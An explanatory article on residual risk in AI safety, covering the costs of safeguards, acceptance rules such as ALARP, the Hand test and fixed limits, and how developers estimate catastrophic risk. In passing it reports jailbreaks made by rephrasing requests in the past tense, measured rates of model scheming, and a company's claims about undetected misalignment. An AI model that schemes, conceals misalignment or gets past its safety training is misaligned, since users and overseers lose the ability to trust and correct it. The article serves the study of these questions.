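# Development Cost, Engineering Effort and Residual Risk in AI Safety

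## What residual risk is and what safety costs

Residual risk is the risk that remains after someone has taken measures to reduce it. The term comes from engineering and product safety, where designers of cars, power stations and toys have long had to decide how much danger to accept in a useful product. Developers of artificial intelligence face the same decision with general-purpose models, which power chatbots and software agents and can answer questions, write code and carry out tasks in almost any subject. Every safeguard takes money or time, or makes the model less useful, and none removes the danger altogether. Developers, and the governments that regulate them, therefore have to decide how much to spend on reducing the risk.

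### Hazard, risk and what remains

*Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for writers of safety standards from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of that harm and its severity. Inherent risk is the level of risk before anyone acts to reduce it, and residual risk is the level afterwards. *The Orange Book* (2004), a British government handbook on risk management, adds that the figure for residual risk assumes the measures taken to reduce it work, so a low figure in a company's risk register is reliable only if they do.

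van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, illustrate the idea with a playground. The height of a climbing frame is a hazard. The risk is the chance that a child falls, combined with the injury that follows, and the inherent risk is that of a tall frame over concrete with no rail. A rail makes falls rarer, and soft ground makes them less harmful. Children still fall, so some risk remains. A frame half a metre high would be safer again, and no child would want to climb it.

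*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces what a developer can do about one example of a hazard, an AI model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon. The model gains this ability in pre-training, when it learns from a body of text too large for the developer to remove everything relevant to weapons. The developer can then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer, including refusals of dangerous requests. Some requests still get through, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. The risk that remains after both is the residual risk, and a "risk owner" has to accept it or pay for more safety work. Training on human ratings also tends to make models flatter their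 users, so in this example the developer accepts more flattery in exchange for less help with weapons.

A formula makes the parts visible. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, writes the expected loss from a failure as a product:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of that harm

In a hypothetical example, an AI agent that handles refunds wrongly approves one request in 1,000, and each mistake costs $200, so the inherent risk is 20 cents per request. If a separate check catches nine in ten of these mistakes, the residual risk is 0.001 × 0.1 × $200, or 2 cents per request. The formula covers only harm that begins with a failure, and a model that gives a poisoner accurate chemistry information may be working as designed. Srivastava separately treats misuse and harm from intended behaviour.

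### Why the remainder is never zero

Every product keeps some residual risk, according to ISO/IEC. One reason specific to general-purpose models is that the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about weaknesses in national plans against biological threats. A student, a health official and an attacker could all ask this in the same words. Safety engineers normally prefer to remove a hazard through design, because built-in protection tends to last, while guards fail and people ignore warnings. Developers of general-purpose models can only partly do this, because removing the knowledge also removes its legitimate uses.

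Testing cannot eliminate the risk either, because nobody can try every request that users will make. Researchers have bypassed safety training just by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense. Bengio and colleagues describe one project that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers can train against attacks they have seen, but attackers adapt, and *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, warns that filters built this way may miss new attacks. It adds that two abilities can create a danger when combined. An agent that can both read untrusted web pages and send money is one example.

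A developer could eliminate the risk from its own model by never releasing or using it, but it would then lose all the benefits. *Framing Risk* (2023), guidance from the American standards agency NIST, cautions that trying to eliminate all risk can be counterproductive because it wastes resources that would do more good elsewhere. Still, risk that cannot be eliminated is not always acceptable. The same guidance advises developers to stop developing and using a system while it poses catastrophic risks that they cannot yet manage.

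### Five kinds of cost

Engineering work comes before release. Staff filter the training data, attack the model to find its weaknesses, train it to refuse harmful requests and build the controls around it. Filtering alone is expensive because the datasets are so large, and it makes errors, partly because the text is in many languages and partly because whether a passage is harmful depends on context. In principle the developer pays for this work once per model, but in practice attackers find new ways around the safeguards, and the developer has to pay for some of the work again.

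Running costs recur with every request. A filter that reads each question and answer needs its own computing power, so its cost grows with use, whereas refusal training costs about the same for a thousand users as for a billion. The developer initially pays the computing bill but can pass it on through higher prices.

When safeguards make a model less useful, the loss falls mainly on users. A safeguard may block a virologist's harmless question, which is called a false refusal. "Unlearning", a kind of training that suppresses chosen knowledge, can damage the model's other abilities. Sandboxing, which cuts an AI agent off from the internet or from a computer's files, prevents the agent from doing some of the tasks people wanted it for. Little of this loss appears in the developer's accounts unless customers leave.

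Delaying a model's release reduces the developer's sales and leaves users without the model in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that holds a model back for more tests risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. If all competitors had to wait equally long, most of that loss would disappear, but users would still have to wait.

Proving safety to others also costs money. Even a developer that is confident in its model may have to convince a regulator or a large customer, which takes documents, outside audits and perhaps a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The developer pays for most of this, but taxpayers fund the experts that public regulators need. Proof does not lower risk by itself. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", a case that merely rubber-stamps a finished product. They want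 developers to build the argument from the start of development, when it can still expose gaps in the safeguards and the money spent on it also buys some safety.

The performance, speed and money that developers give up for safety are together called the safety tax. The harm that remains falls largely on other people. NIST points out that residual risk directly affects users and communities, and many of those people never chose the product. When someone uses an AI system to make a fake sexual image of a real person, the victim suffers the psychological and social harm. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality when the firm that causes it does not pay for it. A developer pays for most of a safeguard but collects only part of the benefit, which gives it a reason to invest too little in safety. Lawsuits could make developers pay for some of the harm, but Bengio and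 colleagues are uncertain whether existing liability law can do this, because victims will struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice. Van Lier and colleagues add that even a low risk may be ethically unjustified if it falls entirely on workers or vulnerable users while someone else has the power to accept it.

### Diminishing returns and the shifting curve

*Belief at Risk* (2026), a paper on measuring the risk of AI agents, offers a simple way to count what a safeguard achieves. Its effectiveness, κ, is the share of incidents that it prevents:

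κ = 1 − (incidents after ÷ incidents before)

residual risk = (1 − κ) × original risk

A safeguard that cuts incidents from 1,000 a year to 200 has a κ of 0.8. If a second safeguard acts on the remaining 200, its κ is the fraction of those 200 that it prevents. The table shows how this works for an imaginary chatbot with four layers of safeguards, using invented figures.

| Safeguard | Yearly cost | κ | Incidents prevented | Incidents left | Cost per incident prevented |
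|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 1,000 | – |
| Refusal training | $1 million | 0.80 | 800 | 200 | $1,250 |
| Filters on questions and answers | $2 million | 0.75 | 150 | 50 | about $13,300 |
| Monitoring of accounts | $4 million | 0.60 | 30 | 20 | about $133,300 |
| Identity checks on users | $8 million | 0.50 | 10 | 10 | $800,000 |

The first million dollars prevents 800 incidents, while the last eight million, more than half the total spending, prevents ten. Part of this decline occurs because each layer has fewer incidents left to prevent. Four layers with a κ of 0.8 each would prevent 800, 160, 32 and then about 6. The rest occurs because κ itself falls, as requests that get past the early layers tend to come from more skilful or more determined people. Layers can also fail on the same requests. If a phrase that gets past the model also gets past the filter, a developer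 who measured each κ separately and multiplied the results would overstate the protection.

The order of the rows matters too, since ISO/IEC puts safe design ahead of guards, and guards ahead of warnings to users. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) arranges AI safeguards in a similar hierarchy, from training data through the model and the surrounding system to the wider world, on the grounds that the level at which a measure acts indicates how effective it is. The most effective measure may not be the cheapest. Data filtering is at the top of that hierarchy, and its high cost is one of the obstacles to using it. A developer who buys the cheapest protection first may end up with many guards around a model that could have been safer to begin with.

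The figures so far assume that the technology does not change. Suppose engineers invent a filter that costs $1 million instead of $2 million and has a κ of 0.9 instead of 0.75. Refusal training and the new filter together leave 20 incidents a year for $2 million, a level that previously took three layers and $7 million to reach. The whole curve has moved, lowering both cost and risk. New training methods may have a similar effect. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, used deliberative alignment to cut the rate of scheming (a model covertly pursuing aims of its own) from over 10% to under 1%. That is a large drop in risk, but it does not establish that the method was cheap.

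For this reason ISO/IEC advises reviewing the tolerable level of risk whenever new technology or knowledge makes further improvement affordable. Residual risk that was reasonable to accept last year may be careless to accept today. The curve can also shift toward higher risk. A new attack lowers the κ of every layer it defeats, and a more capable model can raise the inherent risk that all the layers start from.

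### Harms that can be counted and harms that cannot

The table depends on having incidents to count. Wrong refunds, false refusals and bad answers happen often enough for a developer to compare the counts before and after a change. The developer can't make that comparison for a catastrophe, such as an epidemic that someone started with a model's help. If there were no incidents before or after the safeguard was added, the formula for κ becomes zero divided by zero, so κ is undefined.

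Expected loss can hide the difference between frequent small errors and a rare disaster. Suppose an error that costs $100 happens 10,000 times a year, and a disaster that would cost $10 billion has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year. Both have an expected loss of $1 million a year. A developer whose estimate for the small errors is wrong by a factor of ten will know within weeks and can compensate the people affected, but the same mistake about the disaster could go unnoticed for decades. OPSS's *Risk Lexicon* (2021), a glossary from the British product safety regulator, prescribes expert judgement where data are missing, with the reasons for the estimate and its uncertainty stated. That is sensible, but an expert's estimate of a catastrophic risk is a much weaker basis for spending than a count of small errors.

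Multiplying probability by severity stops working for the most extreme harms. Feakins and colleagues observe that the severity of human extinction appears infinite, so even a negligible probability of it yields an infinite risk. The calculation would then justify any expense and could not rank one safeguard above another. Van Lier and colleagues argue that a low probability is not enough to make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable, but they would tolerate fairly frequent failures whose effects are contained and easy to repair. A developer therefore cannot manage both kinds of harm through a single total.

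A developer also has to make its decisions in a workable order. It first needs an acceptance rule, the test for whether to accept a residual risk, because an estimate is of little use without something to compare it with. It then estimates the remaining risk, by counting where possible and otherwise by judgement, and measures what each further safeguard would cost and achieve. The developer can use those figures to decide when to stop spending on a particular risk, and a laboratory or a government can use them as the basis for a total budget. Companies and European and American legislators have begun to answer these questions in different ways.

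## Choosing a rule for how much risk is acceptable

Engineers, judges and regulators have developed five main kinds of acceptance rule, which lead to very different spending on the same facts. Suppose a developer's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of enabling a cyberattack that does $1 billion of harm, an expected loss of $1 million a year. The developer can buy up to three safeguards. A is a filter on requests, B is a team that watches accounts for suspicious activity, and C restricts the model to customers the developer has vetted. Most of C's cost is lost sales.

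| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Effect | Yearly chance of attack afterwards | Expected harm prevented per year | Cost ÷ harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.3 million | halves the risk | 1 in 2,000 | $500,000 | 0.6 |
| B | $1.5 million | halves the rest | 1 in 4,000 | $250,000 | 6 |
| C | $20 million | removes 90% of what is left | 1 in 40,000 | $225,000 | about 89 |

### As far as technically possible

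Under the strictest rule, a developer must take every technically possible measure, whatever the cost. This developer would buy all three safeguards and spend $21.8 million a year to prevent $975,000 of expected harm. Nobody has to estimate a probability or put a price on a life, so a company cannot avoid a safeguard by producing a convenient estimate. But a developer can almost always add another measure, such as a second filter behind the first, and the rule, taken literally, has no stopping point.

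Medical-device makers and European officials argued for years over whether companies could consider cost when deciding which risks were acceptable. ISO 14971, the international standard for medical-device risk management, let manufacturers set their own policy on acceptable risk. Guidance in its 2007 edition described ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which allows a company to weigh cost. But European law required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible". When the European standards bodies reissued the standard as EN ISO 14971 in 2012, they kept the main text and added annexes listing where it departed from the law. According to the annexes, "as far as possible" ruled out economic considerations, and a manufacturer could not ignore a risk just because it was negligible.

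Manufacturers objected that this was unworkable. The maker of an insulin pump could always add another sensor, and a pump that costs twice as much reaches fewer patients. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 settled part of the dispute by defining the phrase to mean that manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. A manufacturer may therefore leave out a sensor that would make the pump too heavy to wear, because patients would lose more than they gained, but may not leave one out merely to protect its profits. It is less clear whether a price rise that puts the pump out of patients' reach counts as a lost benefit. For high-risk AI systems, the EU's AI Act instead uses the phrase "as far as technically feasible".

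The rule can also be too lenient. Van Lier and colleagues point out that a developer may take every available measure and still have a system whose remaining risk society should not accept. A technology can be so immature that it remains dangerous even with all the known safeguards, and a rule based only on effort would still allow its release.

### Cost-benefit and the Hand test

A developer that follows plain cost-benefit analysis buys a safeguard only if it prevents more expected harm than it costs. In the imaginary case, the developer would buy safeguard A, which costs $300,000 and prevents $500,000 of expected harm, and reject B and C.

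American courts know this reasoning from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank with a cargo of flour, while the man who should have been looking after it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand, deciding the case in 1947, wrote the duty of care as a formula. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss. The owner is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

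B < P × L

Keeping someone on board during working hours would have cost little compared with the expected damage from a drifting barge, so the owner bore part of the loss. When a precaution reduces the risk without eliminating it, P × L must be the expected harm that the precaution would prevent. By that test, the imaginary developer would be negligent if it left out A, but not if it left out B. The idea of "unreasonable risk", a phrase that also appears in American AI bills, comes partly from the Hand test.

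The argument for the cost-benefit rule is that safety money is limited. Spending $1.5 million on B would prevent $250,000 of harm here, but spending it on five safeguards as good as A, for five other models, would prevent $2.5 million. A developer or country that ignores how much harm each dollar prevents ends up with more harm for the same spending.

Cost-benefit analysis needs a price for everything, including lives. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists such prices in its *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*: £1,336,800 (in 2003 values) for a death, twice that for a death from cancer, and £300 for a slight injury. Plain cost-benefit analysis also adds up gains and losses without regard to who receives them, so a dollar that the developer saves cancels a dollar of harm to a stranger. For human extinction, setting the price is itself a problem.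 *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses the field's slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity, instead solves for the maximum probability of extinction that a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for the faster economic growth that AI might bring. This makes the trade-off explicit, but the planner still has to decide how much growth is worth how much risk to everyone alive.

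### ALARP and gross disproportion

British law requires a company to take a safety precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so a cost slightly above the benefit is no excuse. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when the side of an unsupported underground roadway collapsed. The judgment, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes, requires the owner to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner has to prove that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate. The court also held that cost counts for less as the risk grows, aIpassage that HSE's guidance features prominently. The European Commission later challenged the British approach as too weak for EU law on worker safety, and lost in 2007.

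HSE's checklist makes the test a matter of arithmetic:

a measure is reasonably practicable if cost ÷ benefit ≤ disproportion factor

The factor starts at 1 and rises with the size of the risk, although HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely. The checklist gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. At HSE's prices, that harm comes to about £37 million. The chance of the explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year and the plant will run for 25 years, so eliminating the risk is worth £9,283. With a factor of 10, the most the company might reasonably have to spend is about £93,000, or less than £4,000 a year. Even a factor of 10 justifies little spending when the estimated probability is very low.

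With the same factor, the imaginary AI developer buys A and B. B costs six times the harm it prevents, which is within the limit, while C costs 89 times. The result depends on the factor, since B would fail at a factor of five, and on how the developer groups its options. If it presented B and C as one package, they would cost $21.5 million and prevent $475,000 of harm, a ratio of 45, and the developer could reject both. Regulators therefore need to see each measure costed separately.

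HSE also limits what a company may count as a cost or a benefit. The company may count installation, training, maintenance and continuing losses of production, but it must subtract any savings from the measure and leave out "gold plating". If a delay only postpones production, the company may count little more than the interest on the postponed income. Benefits include avoided harm to workers, the public and the environment, and avoided spending on emergency services. HSE discounts future benefits by at most 1.5% a year and future costs by at least 3.5%, so over 25 years a pound of yearly benefit is worth about a quarter more than a pound of yearly cost. According to slides from the UK Ministry of Defence (2019), HSE will not consider the company's size or financial position, so a start-up could not reject a measure as unaffordable if a large laboratory would have to pay for it.

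One of these limits fits AI badly. HSE counts only costs to the company itself, not costs to the public. Much of the burden of AI safeguards falls on users, such as the virologist whose harmless question a filter blocks. The developer could count the sales it loses when such users leave, but not the research they fail to do. A regulator that copied the British rule unchanged would therefore tend to require too many of the safeguards that mainly burden users.

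The case for the tilt is strong where, as with AI, the people at risk are not the people who save the money, and where companies have reason to underestimate the danger. ALARP also does not depend only on calculation. HSE does not let a company use cost-benefit analysis to justify a risk that is intolerable in itself, or to avoid established good practice unless its alternative is at least as effective. Decades of experience have settled what good practice is in chemical engineering. AI developers have far less established practice to go on, so they would have to rely more on cost-benefit analysis, which is the weaker part of the method.

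### Fixed limits

A regulator can instead set a maximum risk. Under a limit of 1 in 30,000 a year, the imaginary developer has to buy all three safeguards, because A and B together leave the risk at 1 in 4,000 and any pair that includes C leaves it at at least 1 in 20,000. If all three together were not enough, the developer could not release the model.

This approach owes much to nuclear power. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces it to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial reactors, and who argued that any answer to "How safe is safe enough?" had to consider public attitudes. According to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, the American nuclear regulator expects operators to keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and the chance of a large radioactive release below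 1 in a million. Aviation authorities require manufacturers to show that a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system will occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. In the industries that Behrens and Özcan compared, government agencies commonly decide what risk is acceptable, and companies must prove they meet the standard. Governments often took on this role only after a disaster. The United States, for example, passed its law on the safety of federal dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed.

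A limit must also specify what it applies to, which is harder to decide for AI than for reactors. If a regulator applied a limit of 1 in 30,000 a year to each model separately, and 100 models just met it with independent risks, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 1 in 300 a year. The regulator also has to choose between limiting individual risk, the yearly chance that a particular person dies, and societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people. Suppose an AI system creates a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an epidemic that kills ten million people. Averaged over the world's eight billion people, each person's added risk of death is about 1 in 80 million a year, far below the 1 in a million that British regulators treat as broadly acceptable. Few people would accept the risk of such an epidemic for that reason. To address societal risk, British nuclear inspectors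 have a separate target for accidents that kill 100 people or more.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, ask whether the most capable AI models should have such limits. Developers more often use capability thresholds, which are stated abilities that trigger stronger safeguards. A risk threshold would refer to the harm itself, such as a rule that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. The main argument for risk thresholds is that they are more principled. The ability to write malicious code matters because of the harm it may cause, which also depends on who can use the model, which safeguards surround it and how well the victims can defend themselves. For example, two models with equal hacking skill pose different risks if only one developer vets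 its customers.

The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. Suppose the limit is 1 in 30,000 and a developer estimates its risk at 1 in 40,000. If that estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, the true figure could be anywhere from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 400,000, so the developer cannot tell whether it meets the limit. Testers can check far more easily whether a model can carry out a particular hacking task. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to set risk thresholds first, use them to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and then base their decisions mainly on the capabilities. They would give risk thresholds a more direct role if estimates improved, and they consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set them. This is a reasonable compromise, but someone still has to estimate how much risk a capability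 brings before deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold.

Choosing the numerical limit is a separate problem. *Affirmative safety* (2024) gives three limits purely as illustrations: 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons that create a major risk to global security, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. Many people would dispute that the limit for concentration of power should be a hundred times looser than the limit for biological weapons, and engineering calculations can't settle that disagreement.

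Limits used alone have two further weaknesses. They give a developer just below the limit no reason to buy even a very cheap improvement, and they may require one just above it to spend enormous sums for a small gain, as with C. British regulators address the first weakness by combining rules. They refuse to tolerate risks above an upper limit, demand no further measures below a much lower one, and apply ALARP in between.

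### Comparison with existing risk

Under the last of the five rules, a new product is acceptable if it is no more dangerous than what people already live with. French railway engineers use a version that requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. The product can be compared with human performance, everyday activities or competitors' products. If a rival already sells a model with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of enabling the same attack, the imaginary developer matches that risk without buying anything.

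The best reason to compare a model's risk with its rivals' is that withholding a model achieves little if the danger exists anyway. A filter on one developer's model doesn't stop an attacker who can get the same help from a rival's. Developers and researchers therefore speak of marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. But a model that is no riskier than its rival may still add a great deal of risk. The second model adds little if both would attract the same attackers, but it roughly doubles the total if they reach different attackers or fail in different ways.

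Marginal risk also has to be measured against a baseline, and Koessler and colleagues discuss the problem of choosing one. A developer could compare its new model with a world without AI, with the models on sale today or with its own previous version, and the answers may differ widely. When all developers compare themselves with one another, none has to improve. A baseline that moves with the market also allows risk to creep upwards. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the tenth could be about 2.6 times as risky as the starting point.

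In 1969 Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from everyday activities such as driving and skiing, and found that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they choose them than when others impose them. Victims of AI-assisted cyberattacks usually haven't chosen the risk, so the risk a motorist accepts is a poor guide to what they should have to bear.

### When the estimate is wrong

Four of the five rules depend on the estimate of 1 in 1,000. The next table shows the cheapest way to satisfy each rule if the true chance is ten times higher or lower. It assumes that the share of the risk each safeguard removes does not depend on which others are in place.

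| Rule | True chance 1 in 100 | True chance 1 in 1,000 | True chance 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As far as technically possible | A, B and C | A, B and C | A, B and C |
| Cost-benefit | A and B | A | none |
| ALARP with a factor of 10 | A, B and C | A and B | A |
| Limit of 1 in 30,000 | no release, since 1 in 4,000 remains | A, B and C | A and B |
| No riskier than a rival at 1 in 1,000 | C | none | none |

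A tenfold error in the risk estimate changes the ALARP answer as much as switching to another rule would. Under a fixed limit the consequences are greater still, because a developer that underestimates the risk releases a model it should have held back. HSE's checklist offers a partial remedy. If the inputs could be wrong by a factor of three, a measure whose cost-benefit ratio is less than three times the disproportion factor is not clearly unreasonable, so the company should not reject it on that evidence. C's ratio is almost nine times the disproportion factor of ten. Its rejection would therefore survive a threefold error in the estimate but not a tenfold one, which is a modest uncertainty for a kind of attack that has never happened.

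### Irreversible harm

The hypothetical harm was a sum of money, which an insurer could in principle repay, but no payment can undo an irreversible harm. Van Lier and colleagues, who write about autonomous robots that continue to learn after release, do not accept irreversible harm just because it is unlikely. They would accept a residual risk only if it is limited, justified and open to revision.

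A risk is limited when there are credible bounds on the damage. Whether a risk is limited depends on its likelihood and severity, how many people are exposed and how vulnerable they are, how long the effects last, what resources the system can draw on, and whether many small risks could build up into a large one. Justifying the risk means asking who bears it, who accepts it, and who can obtain protection or redress. Van Lier and colleagues use the philosopher Behnam Taebi's distinction between a risk that people accept and one that is ethically acceptable. People may put up with a technology because they lack information or have no real alternative, which is a further reason to distrust comparisons with existing risk. The judgement must also stay open to revision because circumstances change, as when playground equipment that was once safe begins to burn children as summers grow hotter.

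The five rules do have the gap this argument describes, since cost-benefit and ALARP treat a repairable loss and a permanent one alike if the expected values are equal. But the argument is hard to apply as a complete rule. Almost any powerful technology has some tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe, so if no probability is low enough, developers could release nothing. Van Lier and colleagues do not give a threshold or a procedure for setting one. Their conditions work better as a constraint on the other rules. Where harm would be irreversible, the developer must first limit how bad it can get, for instance by restricting what the system can access, and only then may weigh the cost of making it less likely.

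### What the public and experts would accept

The most precise figures on how much risk people would tolerate from a machine come from research on self-driving cars. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept various rates of traffic risk, and fitted a curve to the answers. Respondents would tolerate self-driving cars that were four to five times as safe as existing traffic, which means preventing 75% to 80% of deaths (Insurance Journal, 2018). They would find the risk broadly acceptable only after a hundredfold improvement, which is about the level of trains and commercial aircraft. In four later studies in China and South Korea, Liu, Wang and Vincent again found that people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers.

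People in these studies thought a machine should pose less risk than already exists. In the imaginary case, a fourfold improvement on the rival's 1 in 1,000 would require safeguards A and B, and a hundredfold improvement would be impossible even with all three. These findings may not apply to AI misuse, because a driver gets an obvious personal benefit from a car and many victims of misuse would get none. That difference would probably make people stricter about AI.

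Surveys about AI itself have been less exact. UQ News (2026), the University of Queensland's news service, reported that 94% of 933 Australians surveyed expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. It put aviation's risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year, and said experts' assessments of AI risk were at least 4,000 times higher. Multiplying 150 deaths by 4,000 gives about 600,000 a year. The 94% figure shows that people expect a high level of safety, but not what they would give up to get it.

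The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. In the poll, 64% wanted no superhuman AI ever, or none until it is proven safe and controllable, and 5% wanted development as quickly as possible. The institute campaigns for such restrictions. Taken literally, "proven safe" allows no residual risk, a standard that no car or aircraft meets. But 73% favoured slow, heavily regulated development, and about as many wanted extensive testing before release, as with pharmaceuticals, so respondents may have meant something closer to what they expect of medicines.

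Experts' estimates suggest that the risks from AI may be far above the limits used in other fields. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a study in which 272 specialists from 37 countries gave anonymous estimates over three rounds. They judged that, on current trends, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Ten per cent over five years is about 2% a year, or 200 times the American benchmark for damage to a reactor core, an accident that would usually do far less harm. With cost-effective safeguards in place, the experts still put five of the risks above 10%. The researchers did not, however, ask the experts how much risk they would accept.

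Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, came closer to asking experts which rule they would choose. In autumn 2024 they invited 379 people from government, business, universities and civil society to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part. The table gives the average scores for statements about acceptance rules.

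| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| There should be a level above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Different kinds of harm should have different risk thresholds | 1.22 |
| There should be a level below which risk is broadly acceptable | 0.91 |
| Between the two, companies should add safeguards unless the cost is grossly disproportionate | 0.90 |
| Limits in other safety-critical industries should guide the thresholds | 0.61 |
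| Cost-benefit analysis should guide the thresholds | 0.59 |
| The risks people accept in everyday life should guide the thresholds | −0.02 |

The experts thus leaned towards the British combination of an upper limit, a lower limit and ALARP in between, and did not support limits based on everyday risks. They also agreed that limits from other industries may not suit AI (0.82). They firmly rejected letting AI companies alone set thresholds (−1.43), were mildly against leaving this to governments alone (−0.42) and favoured panels of several interested groups (1.08). Schuett and colleagues did not ask for a number, and they acknowledge that respondents may have inferred from a questionnaire about thresholds that thresholds are desirable.

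Respondents were much less sure that a threshold should be binding. A strict rule barring a company from releasing a system that exceeds the limit scored 0.00, mainly because respondents did not trust current methods of estimating the risk.

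## Estimating the risk that remains

The examples so far use an assumed 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack. A real developer has to estimate that chance, usually for an event that has never happened. Safety engineers do this by splitting the path from product to harm into steps and studying each one separately.

### From model to harm, step by step

The developer lists, in order, every step that must happen for the harm to occur. It gives each one a probability, assuming all the earlier steps have happened, and multiplies the probabilities. It then repeats the calculation with the safeguards in place. The table shows both calculations for the imaginary cyberattack, with invented numbers. As before, safeguard A is a filter on requests and safeguard B is a team that watches accounts.

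| Step | No safeguards | With A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A capable criminal group tries to use the model for a major attack this year | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The model gives the group the help it wants | 1 | 0.5 |
| The group finishes before the developer closes its accounts | 1 | 0.5 |
| The help turns an attack that would have failed into one that works | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The damage reaches $1 billion | 0.05 | 0.05 |
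| All of the above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 4,000 |

The developer can test its filter and its monitoring team. The other three numbers depend on criminals and their victims, and the developer mostly has to guess them.

If the guess about damage is ten times too low, because thousands of hospitals rely on the same software supplier, the last probability is 0.5 and the residual risk is 1 in 400. If instead the model's help makes a difference in only one attack in 100, the residual risk is 1 in 40,000. Under a limit of 1 in 30,000, the model could be released in the second case but not in the first. A tenfold error in any step makes the final estimate wrong by a factor of ten, so measuring the filter to three decimal places cannot make up for a poor guess about the criminals.

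Errors in several steps may partly cancel. If each of the three guessed numbers could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, their product could be wrong by a factor of 27 at worst. If the errors are independent, the likely range is about a factor of seven. Errors with a common cause, such as a team's optimism about its own product, do not cancel.

The estimate also comes out too low if the safeguards fail together. If every group that gets past the filter also knows how to hide from the monitoring team, the third probability goes back to 1 and the residual risk is 1 in 2,000. The estimate is also too low if the developer leaves out a path. Suppose thieves could steal the model and run it without any safeguards, and this route adds a risk of 1 in 5,000 a year. Added to the original estimate, this brings the total to about 1 in 2,200, and no improvement to the filter could bring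 it below 1 in 5,000.

### Estimates from experts

Few organisations have published numbers for a complete path to catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute did so in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), a survey of biosecurity experts and experienced forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. If AI models could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, the estimate rose to 1.5%. Adding safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA lowered it to 0.4%. By these figures, the two measures together would remove almost all of the risk that AI adds. However, these estimates are opinions that nobody can check against a record of such epidemics.

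Companies often make the same kind of argument in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out eight main claims about misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. One claim is that undetected, severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Another is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. A reader who takes these phrases to mean 1% and 70% would put the chance that such misalignment exists and the safeguards fail at 0.3%. A reader who takes them to mean 10% and 55% would get 4.5%, fifteen times as much. Words may be more honest when nobody can measure the probability, but a regulator cannot easily compare them with a numerical limit.

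### A trial with real novices

Researchers can measure one of the guessed steps, whether a model's help makes the difference, by giving some people the model and others only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. The other 76 could search the web but not use AI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone with a harmless virus on laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

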